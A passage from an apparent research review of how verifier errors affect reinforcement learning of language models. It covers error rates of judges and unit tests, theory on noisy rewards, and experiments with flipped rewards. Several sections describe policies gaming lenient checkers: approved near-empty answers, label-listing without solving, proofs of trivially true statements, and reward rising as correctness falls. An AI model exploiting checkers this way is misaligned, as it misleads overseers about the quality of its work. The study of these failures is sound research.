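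*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) also reports low error rates in both directions, for a checker of scientific software output calibrated on 35,873 test cases. On 200 new cases judged by people, the checker wrongly accepted 2.0% and wrongly rejected 2.0%. However, its developers constructed the cases, and a policy in training may produce other kinds of errors.

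### Tests written by models

A model can easily write the missing tests, but they are often defective. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block supposed exploits on 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran the tests on the reference patches. On three of the tasks, only the correct fix had passed, so there was no exploit to block. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference patch. The faults included wrong import paths and a test that required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Training with such tests would replace false positives with false negatives.

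A language model was not much help in sorting the good tests from the bad. It judged whether each test blocked the patch it targeted, and execution showed that 30 of the 61 "yes" answers that could be checked were wrong.

Model-written tests can be worse than random, passing incorrect patches and failing correct ones. *R2E-Gym* (2025), which introduced a set of software tasks for training agents, found that such tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests on some problems.

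### How often model judges err

A model judge typically receives the question, the response and a reference answer, and gives a verdict. This solves the main problem with rule-based checkers, since a language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. But the response's wording can now influence the verdict.

Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, in which a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of incorrect responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no incorrect responses and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so the judge was worse on both types of error. At these rates, if a policy gets 300 of 1,000 responses right, the judge rewards about 251 correct responses and 235 incorrect ones, while the checker rewards about 269 correct responses and no incorrect ones.

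Other judges reject correct responses more often than they accept incorrect ones. El Mansouri and colleagues, also cited in the survey, found that AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A reward model gives a score, so its error rates depend on the cut-off that separates right from wrong, and a stricter cut-off reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The incorrect responses in this test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

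For open-ended answers, a judge often uses a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Gupta and Joshi tested one weak judge, treating the verdicts of a panel of stronger models as correct. They report a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8% with medical rubrics, and rates of 19.8% and 4.4% with science rubrics.

*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) tested judges on the work of an agent that answers questions by searching the web. Simpler versions of its judge noticed obvious failures, such as a crashed tool, but accepted many answers with subtler errors of fact or reasoning. One version tended to check an answer by solving the whole task again, so it could make the same mistakes as the agent.

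Model judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models together were worth about two independent votes.

Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that some judges approved near-empty text that made no attempt at an answer. Average false-positive rates on such text were 6.0% for OpenAI's o1, 14.6% for GPT-4o, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 80.6% for Llama-3-70B. Larger judges did not consistently have lower rates. An audit that uses only genuine attempts at a problem would miss this weakness, but a policy can find it during training, and some training runs have collapsed as a result.

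### Judges and stronger generators

Judges can also become less accurate as the models they judge improve. In *Variation in Verification* (ICLR 2026), Zhou and colleagues tested judges that had no reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge's true negative rate, the share of incorrect responses it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the responses got stronger. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83. At that point $J$ can't exceed 0.17, even if the judge accepts every correct response.

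The judge may still accept fewer wrong responses from a stronger model, because that model makes fewer errors. If a weak model gets 200 of 1,000 problems right and a strong one gets 900, then at these rates the judge accepts 256 of the weak model's 800 wrong answers and 83 of the strong model's 100. But because the judge accepts most of the strong model's wrong answers, it hardly helps that model correct its remaining mistakes.

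The judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues did not train a policy against these judges, and a judge with a reference answer has an easier task, so the size of the effect in RLVR is uncertain.

Zhang found a similar pattern in code, in an exploratory test of two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro. Each model read programs that had passed MBPP's original tests and rated how likely they were to be correct. A judge's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct program above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. DeepSeek scored 0.894 on a small model's programs and 0.617 on its own, while MiMo scored 0.786 and 0.639.

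When the two models judged each other's programs, the scores stayed between 0.59 and 0.64, so leniency towards their own work doesn't seem to explain the drop, although Zhang considers the question unresolved. The test covers only two judges and one benchmark. Most of the wrong programs also had no correct program for the same task to compare with, so the scores may partly reflect which tasks have weak tests.

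A judge's measured accuracy can also change when the judge does not. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with judges that predicted, without running a program, whether it would pass its tests. A 4-billion-parameter judge and a 30-billion-parameter judge both had recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. The lower precision doesn't prove that the smaller judge was more lenient, because each judge saw only the outputs of the policy it was training, and precision drops when fewer responses are correct. A fair comparison would need both judges to mark the same responses.

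### Whether rules reject and judges accept

The table gathers the audits that report both rates for one checker.

| Checker | False positives | False negatives | J | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | Cai and colleagues, in Gupta and Joshi |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | Cai and colleagues, in Gupta and Joshi |
| Reward model, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | El Mansouri and colleagues, in Gupta and Joshi |
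| Weak rubric judge, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Weak rubric judge, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Unit tests, SWE-Bench Pro before repair | 8.5% | 24% | 0.68 | Datacurve, in VentureBeat |
| Unit tests, DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.99 | Datacurve, in VentureBeat |
| Calibrated checker, scientific software | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.96 | *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* |

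Only the two MATH-500 rows allow a fairly direct comparison between types of checker. They fit the claim that rule-based checkers err mainly by rejecting correct answers, while model judges err mainly by accepting wrong ones. The rubric judges also fit this claim, but the reward model does not. The SWE-Bench Pro tests wrongly reject solutions more often than they wrongly accept them, although unit tests are usually expected to do the opposite.

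Rule-based checkers can also accept answers they should reject. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where models should infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only their labels for individual cases. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels without finding the rule.

Even proof checkers have this problem. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five Lean benchmarks that the survey cites reported 4,833 defects, including trivially true statements, which a model can be rewarded for proving without solving the intended problem, and unprovable statements, for which every attempt is rejected.

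Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a checker tests and who built it, and the evidence on unit tests supports this. A checker that accepts only one form of a correct answer rejects the others, while one that tests only part of the task accepts anything that gets that part right. A single test suite can make both errors, by requiring a function name that the task didn't specify and leaving half of the requested change untested.

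## What theory predicts about learning from an imperfect checker

The effect of a verifier's mistakes on the policy depends on more than its error rates. In theory, random errors weaken the learning signal but don't reverse it as long as $J$ is positive. The effect of systematic errors depends much more on which wrong responses the verifier accepts and how often the policy produces them.

### Random errors shrink the signal by J

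Let $r^*$ be the reward an error-free verifier would give, and $r$ the reward the policy actually gets. If errors are random, a correct response earns a reward with probability $1-\text{FNR}$ and an incorrect one with probability $\text{FPR}$. As Gupta and Joshi show, one line covers both cases:

$$E[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. The first term is the same for every response, so it cancels:

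$$E[r_i - \bar{r}] = J\,(r_i^* - \bar{r}^*)$$

Suppose three of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, and the verifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, so $J = 0.7$.

| | Correct rollout | Incorrect rollout | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, error-free verifier | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Advantage before normalising | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Expected reward, noisy verifier | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3625 |
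| Expected advantage before normalising | 0.4375 | −0.2625 | 0 |

Both advantages fall to exactly 0.7 times their error-free values.

These are averages over many such groups. If errors are independent, all eight verdicts in a group are right only 30% of the time, so most updates include at least one wrong verdict, and training has to average these errors out.

The calculation doesn't need errors within a group to be independent, because averages add up the same way whether or not the errors are related. But clustered errors like those Xin measured make the averaging less effective. The clustering was even stronger (0.657) in Xin's preliminary data for a larger, 7-billion-parameter model.

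The calculation requires the two error rates to be the same for every response in the group. They can differ between prompts, so each prompt can have its own $J$. Suppose the answer key to one problem is wrong and a fifth of the policy's incorrect responses match it. The verifier rejects every correct response, so $J = 1 - 0.2 - 1 = -0.2$ for that problem, however good the verifier is on the rest of the dataset.

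### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which errors alter too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, worked out the effect. In Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, random errors shrink the expected gradient by exactly $J$. In standard GRPO the factor is

$$J \times \frac{\sigma^*}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^* = \sqrt{a(1-a)}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}, \qquad \mu = \text{FPR} + J a$$

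where $a$ is the policy's accuracy on the prompt, and $\sigma^*$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the error-free and the actual rewards. In the example above the two are almost equal (0.484 and 0.481), so the factor is 0.705 and the division hardly matters. It matters a lot when the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. The table gives the factor for three verifiers, all with $J = 0.7$.

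| Accuracy on the prompt | False positives only (FPR 0.3) | Both (FPR 0.1, FNR 0.2) | False negatives only (FNR 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 95% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

On a problem that the policy rarely solves, an error-free verifier gives few rewards, so the standard deviation of the rewards is small and dividing by it gives the rare correct response a large advantage. False positives make rewards more common, which reduces that advantage. On an easy problem, false negatives make rewards less common, so the rare mistake gets a smaller negative advantage.

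*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) argues that dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the shrinkage exactly. If every reward in a group were 0.7 times as large, the standard deviation would be too, and the advantages wouldn't change. Hou adds that Adam, the usual optimiser, also cancels any uniform shrinkage, because it divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient.

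A verifier that flips verdicts still gives each response a reward of 0 or 1, so it shrinks the average gap between correct and incorrect responses without multiplying every reward by 0.7. In the worked example, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the shrinkage exactly if the standard deviation were 0.339, but it is 0.481. Adam can compensate for shrinkage that is the same on every prompt, which may be part of why moderate noise often does little harm. It can't restore the relative weight of prompts when the signal is multiplied by 0.32 on one and 0.73 on another, and it doesn't remove the randomness that the flips add.

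The effect of errors also depends on how they are grouped. If a verifier inverts all eight verdicts in some groups and none in the others, the standard deviation stays the same, and the signal is multiplied by exactly $J$ at every accuracy. Flipping individual verdicts at the same rate weakens the signal further on very hard and very easy problems.

### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues extended the analysis from one update to a whole training run. They sort the possible responses to a prompt into a few recurring ways of solving it, and treat the policy as a gambler choosing among slot machines, a standard model known as a multi-armed bandit. They then follow the average change in the policy when each step is very small, which is called a mean-field analysis. With one correct and one incorrect way of solving the problem, accuracy changes at the rate

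$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[a(1-a)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $J/\sigma$ is the gap between the expected advantages of correct and incorrect responses. One factor of $a(1-a)$ is there because an update has to compare both kinds of response. The other comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, which moves probabilities slowly when they are close to 0 or 1.

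Everything in the equation except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction:

- If $J > 0$, accuracy rises towards 100%.
- If $J = 0$, there is no systematic change, only random drift.
- If $J < 0$, accuracy falls towards zero.

Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that any verifier with a positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy and a lower $J$ only delays it. They estimate that training with $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. They tested the predictions by flipping rewards in coding runs.

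The relative delay varies during training, though, because $\sigma$ changes as the policy improves. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts no incorrect ones, so that $J = 0.9$. In a numerical solution of the equation starting from 50% accuracy, training with this verifier takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect one to reduce the error rate to 1%, and more than five times as many to reduce it to 0.1%. When nearly all responses are correct, a perfect verifier gives a low reward only to the few mistakes. The imperfect verifier also gives a low reward to some correct responses, so the mistakes no longer stand out. In a run with a fixed number of steps, this kind of delay looks the same as a lower limit on accuracy.

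The equation also predicts that, even with a perfect verifier, learning is about 12 times slower at 5% accuracy than at 50%. At exactly 0% it never starts, since there is no correct response to reinforce. If there are several correct methods, the one that was most likely at the start eventually replaces the others.

Real training breaks several of the model's assumptions. The model assumes fresh rollouts for every update and steps so small that clipping never takes effect, but many runs reuse a batch for several updates and do clip. It also treats each prompt as a separate problem, although one set of weights serves them all. Error rates may change during the run, but the model assumes that at any given moment they don't depend on which incorrect response the policy gave, which is the assumption real verifiers violate most clearly.

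### A penalty for leaving the reference model

The "rate, not fate" result also assumes no penalty for drifting from the reference model. Many runs include such a penalty, $\beta$, and training then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. Rad and colleagues show that this happens at a single accuracy, which depends on $J$. For positive $J$, it lies between the reference model's accuracy and 100%. At $J = 0$, it equals the reference accuracy. For negative $J$, when the verifier is misleading, it is below the reference accuracy but above zero, so the penalty prevents total collapse but not a loss of accuracy.

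The penalty offsets more of a weaker signal, so noise affects the final result as well as the speed of learning. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that, for GRPO with a fixed penalty and a positive $J$, random errors make the final accuracy strictly lower, though still higher than the reference model's.

A noisy verifier leads to strictly lower accuracy than an error-free one, but the gap can be very small. For the noisy verifier in the worked example and a reference model that solves 20% of attempts, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 84% at $\beta = 0.5$, compared with nearly 100% for an error-free verifier. At $\beta = 0.05$, both end up above 99.9%. The formula also assumes that each round of training finds the best possible policy for the penalised objective before the next round begins. Real runs take a limited number of imperfect steps, so a large gap between a noisy run and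 a clean one may be due more to the training budget than to the effect this theorem describes.

### Why false positives matter most on hard problems

False positives inflate the standard deviation and, even at a low rate, can make up a large share of the rewards on hard problems. The table shows how that share depends on accuracy, for 1,000 rollouts and a verifier that accepts 2% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones.

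| Accuracy on the problem | Correct and rewarded | Incorrect and rewarded | Share of rewarded rollouts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 10 | 98% |
| 5% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 1% | 9 | 20 | 31% |

$J$ is 0.88 in every row. A report that gives only $J$, or only the verifier's accuracy on a mixed set of problems, does not show this difference.

False positives also create updates where there should be none. At 1% accuracy, most groups of eight rollouts contain no correct response, and a perfect verifier would give every response in them zero reward, leaving every advantage at zero. With a false-positive rate of 2%, about 14% of all groups contain no correct response but at least one rewarded one, so their updates reinforce mistakes. A false negative often removes the update from a group that does contain a correct response, which wastes the rollouts but doesn't reinforce a mistake.

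This may explain why, at $J = 0.3$, Rad and colleagues' coding model did slightly better with only false negatives than with only false positives. They take this result as support for their finding about the late stage of training, but that finding predicts faster progress when there are no false negatives. The standard deviation fits the result better, because their model started at an accuracy of about 13%, where the formula gives a signal 2.3 times as strong with only false negatives as with only false positives.

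The same arithmetic limits the accuracy of systems that keep sampling answers until one passes the checker. On the problem with 5% accuracy, such a system would be right 70% of the time, however many attempts it was allowed. Zhang cites earlier work on code that found this kind of ceiling.

If errors are random, though, training may still work even in the case in the bottom row of the table. A correct response is 45 times as likely as an incorrect one to earn the reward, and the undeserved rewards are spread over many different mistakes, so no single mistake is consistently reinforced. The risk is greater when the verifier keeps rewarding the same mistake.

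### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse that situation. Their verifier accepts every correct response and also a fixed set of wrong ones. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong, so that accuracy is $a = p(1-q)$. Training raises $p$, which is the average reward, and nothing in the objective depends on $q$. Accuracy changes at the rate

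$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

The first term is the accuracy gained because the verifier accepts more responses, and the second is the accuracy lost because a larger share of the accepted ones are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls at some point in training if and only if the second term exceeds the first at some point. For example, suppose $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If $q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, accuracy still rises from 0.40 to 0.42. If $q$ rises to 0.4 instead, accuracy drops to 0.36, although the reward curve is the same in both cases.

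They also derive when $q$ grows. Let $s_C$, $s_W$ and $s_R$ be the directions in which changing the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct responses, wrong accepted responses and rejected responses. Then $q$ grows if and only if

$$(s_W - s_C)\cdot(s_C - s_R) + q\,\lVert s_W - s_C\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, and with the directions held fixed it increases with $q$, so wrong answers receive more of each update when they already make up much of the accepted set. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour the accepted wrong answers even more. If it is negative enough, it stops $q$ from growing.

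In the simplest case, with one prompt and one response of each kind, the condition reduces to whether the accepted mistake is more likely than the correct response. Training then widens the gap between them in favor of the more likely one. Moya and colleagues simulated somewhat more complex bandits and found a similar pattern. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, accuracy rose. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

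These results hold exactly only for a fixed verifier and a policy that follows the true gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training uses sampled gradients and Adam. Moya and colleagues tested one such real case by training a small language model with GRPO. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, and 2.2% were correct. The condition on $q$ is also local, so it can hold at one stage of a run and fail at another.

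The assumption that the verifier never rejects a correct response is false for most mathematics checkers. Without it, accuracy can fall even while accepted mistakes become rarer, because correct responses that the verifier rejects may decline more than correct responses that it accepts increase.

### Mistakes shared across prompts

A different theoretical result seems to contradict the idea that accepted mistakes feed on themselves. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from the known solution to the penalised training objective:

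$$P_{\text{best}} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}} \times e^{r/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ and $P_{\text{best}}$ are a response's probabilities under the reference model and under the best policy, $r$ is its reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor. If the reference model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and an accepted mistake 5% of the time, the correct answer is still four times as likely as the mistake after training. The trained model would then keep the reference model's accepted mistakes without favouring them over correct answers.

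The formula gives the best policy under the penalty, while Moya and colleagues follow the path that gradient steps take. A run may stop long before it reaches the optimum, or have no penalty at all. Li and colleagues point out that real runs can also depart from the formula because all prompts share the same weights. If the verifier accepts the wrong answer "12" on some prompts and rejects it on others, training on the first group raises the probability of "12" on every prompt, and training on the second lowers it.

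They tested this on a tiny transformer that multiplies single digits, with 64 prompts and a verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer on each. This kept the false-positive rate fixed while they varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. At the start, 12.8% of rewarded responses were wrong, averaged over prompts. After training, that figure was 2.5% when each prompt had a different accepted wrong answer, and accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 prompts shared the same one, 16.0% of rewarded responses were wrong and accuracy was 84.0%. When they gave each prompt its own parameters, sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

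The increase from 12.8% to 16.0% is within the margin of error, and the median run ended slightly below its starting point. At three times the learning rate, all ten runs with a fully shared mistake amplified it strongly. The ordering is therefore more reliable than the claim that any particular mistake will grow. Under simplifying assumptions that their own model violates, an accepted mistake becomes more likely relative to the correct answer roughly when the share of prompts on which the checker accepts it exceeds the policy's current pass rate, a condition that doesn't include the false-positive rate.

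### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general to tell from the data a run already produces whether correctness is falling while reward rises. Two worlds could have the same verifier, starting model and random choices, but in one every accepted response is correct and in the other some are wrong. The first prompt, response, reward and update are the same in both worlds, so the second step starts from the same model, and so on to the end of the run. The two records are therefore identical, and an alarm based on them goes off in both worlds or in neither.

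The record here includes everything: prompts, responses, rewards, parameters, gradients and anything computed from them. More detailed logging therefore doesn't help. Two further results follow from the same reasoning:

- Even if developers know that some accepted responses are wrong, no method that uses only the record can guarantee to identify which. For any accepted response, there is a possible truth, consistent with the verifier, under which the method is wrong at least half the time.
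- No adjustment to training based only on the record can guarantee to reduce accepted mistakes without also reducing correct responses. This covers the penalty for leaving the reference model, because it depends only on the policy.

The proofs allow any assignment of right and wrong that fits the verifier's verdicts, including absurd ones. In practice, people also have knowledge about the task that the verifier didn't supply, and the theorem doesn't apply when they use it. For example, a monitor that can do arithmetic will detect that 7 × 8 is not 12, and someone who reads a program may see that it only handles the inputs in the tests. Allowing false negatives doesn't help the record-only methods, since it only adds more possible assignments to rule out.

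The result rules out any guarantee based only on reward curves, gradient sizes or the policy's confidence. Detecting accepted mistakes requires independent evidence of correctness, so Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted responses and use the audits to correct the training updates.

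## Experiments with randomly flipped rewards and wrong labels

To test predictions like these, researchers corrupt a trusted checker by a known amount, either by flipping a share of its verdicts at random or by putting wrong answers into the answer key. They then compare the trained model with one trained with clean rewards. Flipping a fraction $p$ of verdicts makes both error rates equal to $p$, so $J = 1 - 2p$, which is 0.2 when 40% of verdicts are flipped and zero at 50%.

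### Flipping every verdict on a question

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, using four responses per problem and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. They flipped the rewards of all four responses for a random share of the problems, so wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. With clean rewards, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of problems flipped, accuracy peaked at 72.02%, and with 50% flipped, the model failed to learn.

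These results agree with $J$ on the direction of learning but not on its speed. At $J = 0.2$, learning should be about five times slower than without noise, yet accuracy levelled off within 150 steps at every noise level below 50%. Adam may partly explain this, because it rescales updates that are uniformly too small.

Lv and colleagues offer another explanation, that responses with wrong answers still contain useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded responses for using phrases from a list of 40, such as "first, I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the responses grew so long that they hit the length limit before giving an answer.

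If rewarding phrases alone can take this model to 70.21%, then checking the answers adds only another 5.6 points, and the run with 40% flips kept 1.8 of them by reaching 72.02%. These are differences between peak scores, so they could easily shift by a point or two in a repeat. The model tolerated the noise well partly because most of its improvement didn't depend on correct verdicts. Flipped rewards can work even without such gains from phrases, because the errors average out when $J$ is positive.

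Results differed for other models. Qwen2.5-3B still learned with 40% of rewards flipped, but more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B dropped to 0% on MATH-500 with only 30% flipped, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than a collapse. This is the clearest failure of the $J$ prediction among the experiments with flipped rewards.

PPO may have made flipped rewards more harmful to a weak model, because it compares each reward with a predicted average instead of with the rewards of other responses to the same problem. Suppose 5% of a model's responses are correct. With clean rewards the prediction is 0.05, so every wrong response gets an advantage of −0.05. With 30% of problems flipped, the prediction rises to 0.32, and wrong responses get −0.32 on normal problems and +0.68 on flipped ones. The average advantage of a wrong response is then −0.02, which still discourages wrong responses,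 but the individual updates are mostly noise. Under GRPO, a group of four wrong responses to a flipped problem would get equal rewards and therefore produce no update. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B also started at about 5%, though its accuracy rose quickly.

Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended requests, using learned reward models of different accuracy. The model trained with the 85%-accurate reward model beat the one trained with the 75%-accurate reward model by a net margin of only 4%, but beat the one trained with the 65%-accurate reward model by about 25%. The least accurate reward model's scores were also bunched around 0.5, so its mistakes may not be the only cause of the drop.

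### Whole groups or single responses

Lv and colleagues flipped rewards for whole questions because they expected flipping them for individual responses to be too mild, only making rewards sparser and slowing convergence. Plesner and colleagues tested both methods and found the opposite.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the 374 training problems of MBPP, sampling 16 responses per problem. The reward was the share of a problem's three unit tests that the program passed, with a penalty of −0.25 for a response containing no code block. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they inverted the test results for all 16 responses with a fixed probability. They scored the models by running the real tests on 90 validation problems and averaging the scores from two fixed points late in training. The untrained model scored 0.487.

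| Groups flipped | $J$ | Runs | Mean score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* bases the claim in its title on the small losses at noise levels up to 20%. Plesner and colleagues warn that the intervals allow larger losses and that the results don't establish a safe level of noise. At 20%, the true loss could be nearly 3 points. The intervals also cover only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so they don't show how the models would do on new ones.

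The 50% row fits the theory less well. With $J$ at zero there should be no systematic change, but the average fell below the untrained model's score, and the runs varied widely. The runs also still had some information to learn from, because the penalty for missing code was never flipped. At their best checkpoints they averaged 0.599, above the starting score, so the models first improved and then got worse.

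The comparison of noise structures used a single rate, 10%. The table gives final scores, mostly from one or two runs each. GLM4 9B is another open-weight model.

| What is flipped | Qwen3-8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every response in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, for single responses | 0.863 | 0.835 |
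| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors shared by the whole group do less damage than individual flips in both models, although $J$ is 0.8 in every noisy row. GRPO's normalisation may explain this. When all 16 programs in a group are correct, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so every advantage is zero. If only one response is flipped, it gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26, so the update strongly suppresses a correct program. With individual flips at a 10% rate, 81% of all-correct groups contain at least one flipped response. All-correct groups become more common as the model improves, so individual flips do the most damage late in training.

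The ranking could be different under PPO, which has no group normalisation, so Lv and colleagues may be right about their own setup. But their result may not hold for GRPO with independent errors.

Llama 3.1 8B also did better on MBPP than in mathematics. Single runs peaked at 0.658 with clean rewards, 0.678 with 5% of groups flipped and 0.643 with 20% flipped. The model alone therefore does not explain the collapse in mathematics, although all three MBPP runs ended well below their peaks.

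As a first check outside coding, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 250 multiple-choice science questions. The best scores, from one run each, were 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with rewards flipped in 30% of groups. The untrained model scored 0.540, so clean training added only 0.060 that noise could have reduced.

### False positives against false negatives at equal J

Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, but their design couldn't separate the effects of the two error types. For each group of responses, they randomly decided once whether to reject all correct results and once whether to accept all wrong ones. If either error occurred alone, every response in the group got the same reward and the update vanished. Swapping the two rates therefore left the training signal essentially unchanged.

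Rad and colleagues avoided this problem by flipping the verdict on each response separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems for two passes (1,410 steps), with eight responses per problem and no penalty for drift. They repeated each setting five times. Accuracy on 594 validation problems started at about 12.8%.

Their equation for the rate of change predicts the speed at the start of training for each setting. The last two columns below compare this predicted speed with the actual gain, each as a multiple of its value for clean rewards.

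| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Final accuracy | Predicted speed | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −0.07 | −1.58 |

For positive $J$, the calculation matches the results fairly well, even though it treats every problem as equally hard. At $J = 0.3$, the model gained 3.2 points when all the errors were false negatives and 1.8 when all were false positives. The test covers one small model that fails most of its attempts, and false positives should hurt such a model most.

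At $J = -0.1$, the equation correctly predicts a decline, but it predicts a slow one, and the model lost almost all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model writes longer responses that run past the length limit. The software gives these zero reward, which adds false negatives and makes $J$ more negative. If so, the error rates weren't fixed, and the model's decline caused more errors, which made the decline worse.

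The runs can't confirm that noise changes only the speed of learning, because the noisy runs with positive $J$ were still below the clean one after 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues don't say where the noisy runs would have ended up.

### Large losses from independent flips

El Mansouri and colleagues found some much larger performance losses in experiments with independent flips. According to Gupta and Joshi, training without correction lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model.

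Three features of their setup could increase the accuracy lost to noisy rewards. The number of passes over the data was fixed, so slower learning would lower final accuracy. A penalty tied the policy to its reference model, which in theory lowers final accuracy whenever rewards are noisy. The setup also lacked clipping, which limits how far one badly marked batch can move the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points.

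Six points is a fifth of the largest loss. The penalty and the fixed budget may account for much of the rest, but nobody has measured how much each contributes, and Gupta and Joshi conclude only that part of the loss may come from the setup. In any case, the wide range of losses is hard to explain with $J$, because $J$ describes only the checker, and in the theory the model matters only through its accuracy and, if there is a penalty, its reference model.

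### Wrong answers in the key

Zhu and Kang corrupted the reference answers instead of the verdicts. Their cleaned dataset had 12,769 problems, each labelled with one of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers. They trained the same model on these labels for three passes with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per problem, and varied the share of wrong labels.

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. Averaged over the benchmarks, the loss relative to clean labels was 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with 100%. With every label wrong, the model lost 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. Each score comes from one answer per problem, so the standard error is about 2 points even on MATH-500, which has 500 problems. The steady trend is therefore better evidence than the 1.5-point loss alone.

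The models trained on wrong labels also wrote responses that were 5.2% to 23.9% shorter than the clean model's. With every label wrong, the trained model had a higher pass@k than the untrained one at $k = 1$ but fell up to 6.1 points behind it at higher $k$. Training made the model slightly more accurate on a single attempt but reduced the range of problems it could solve in several attempts.

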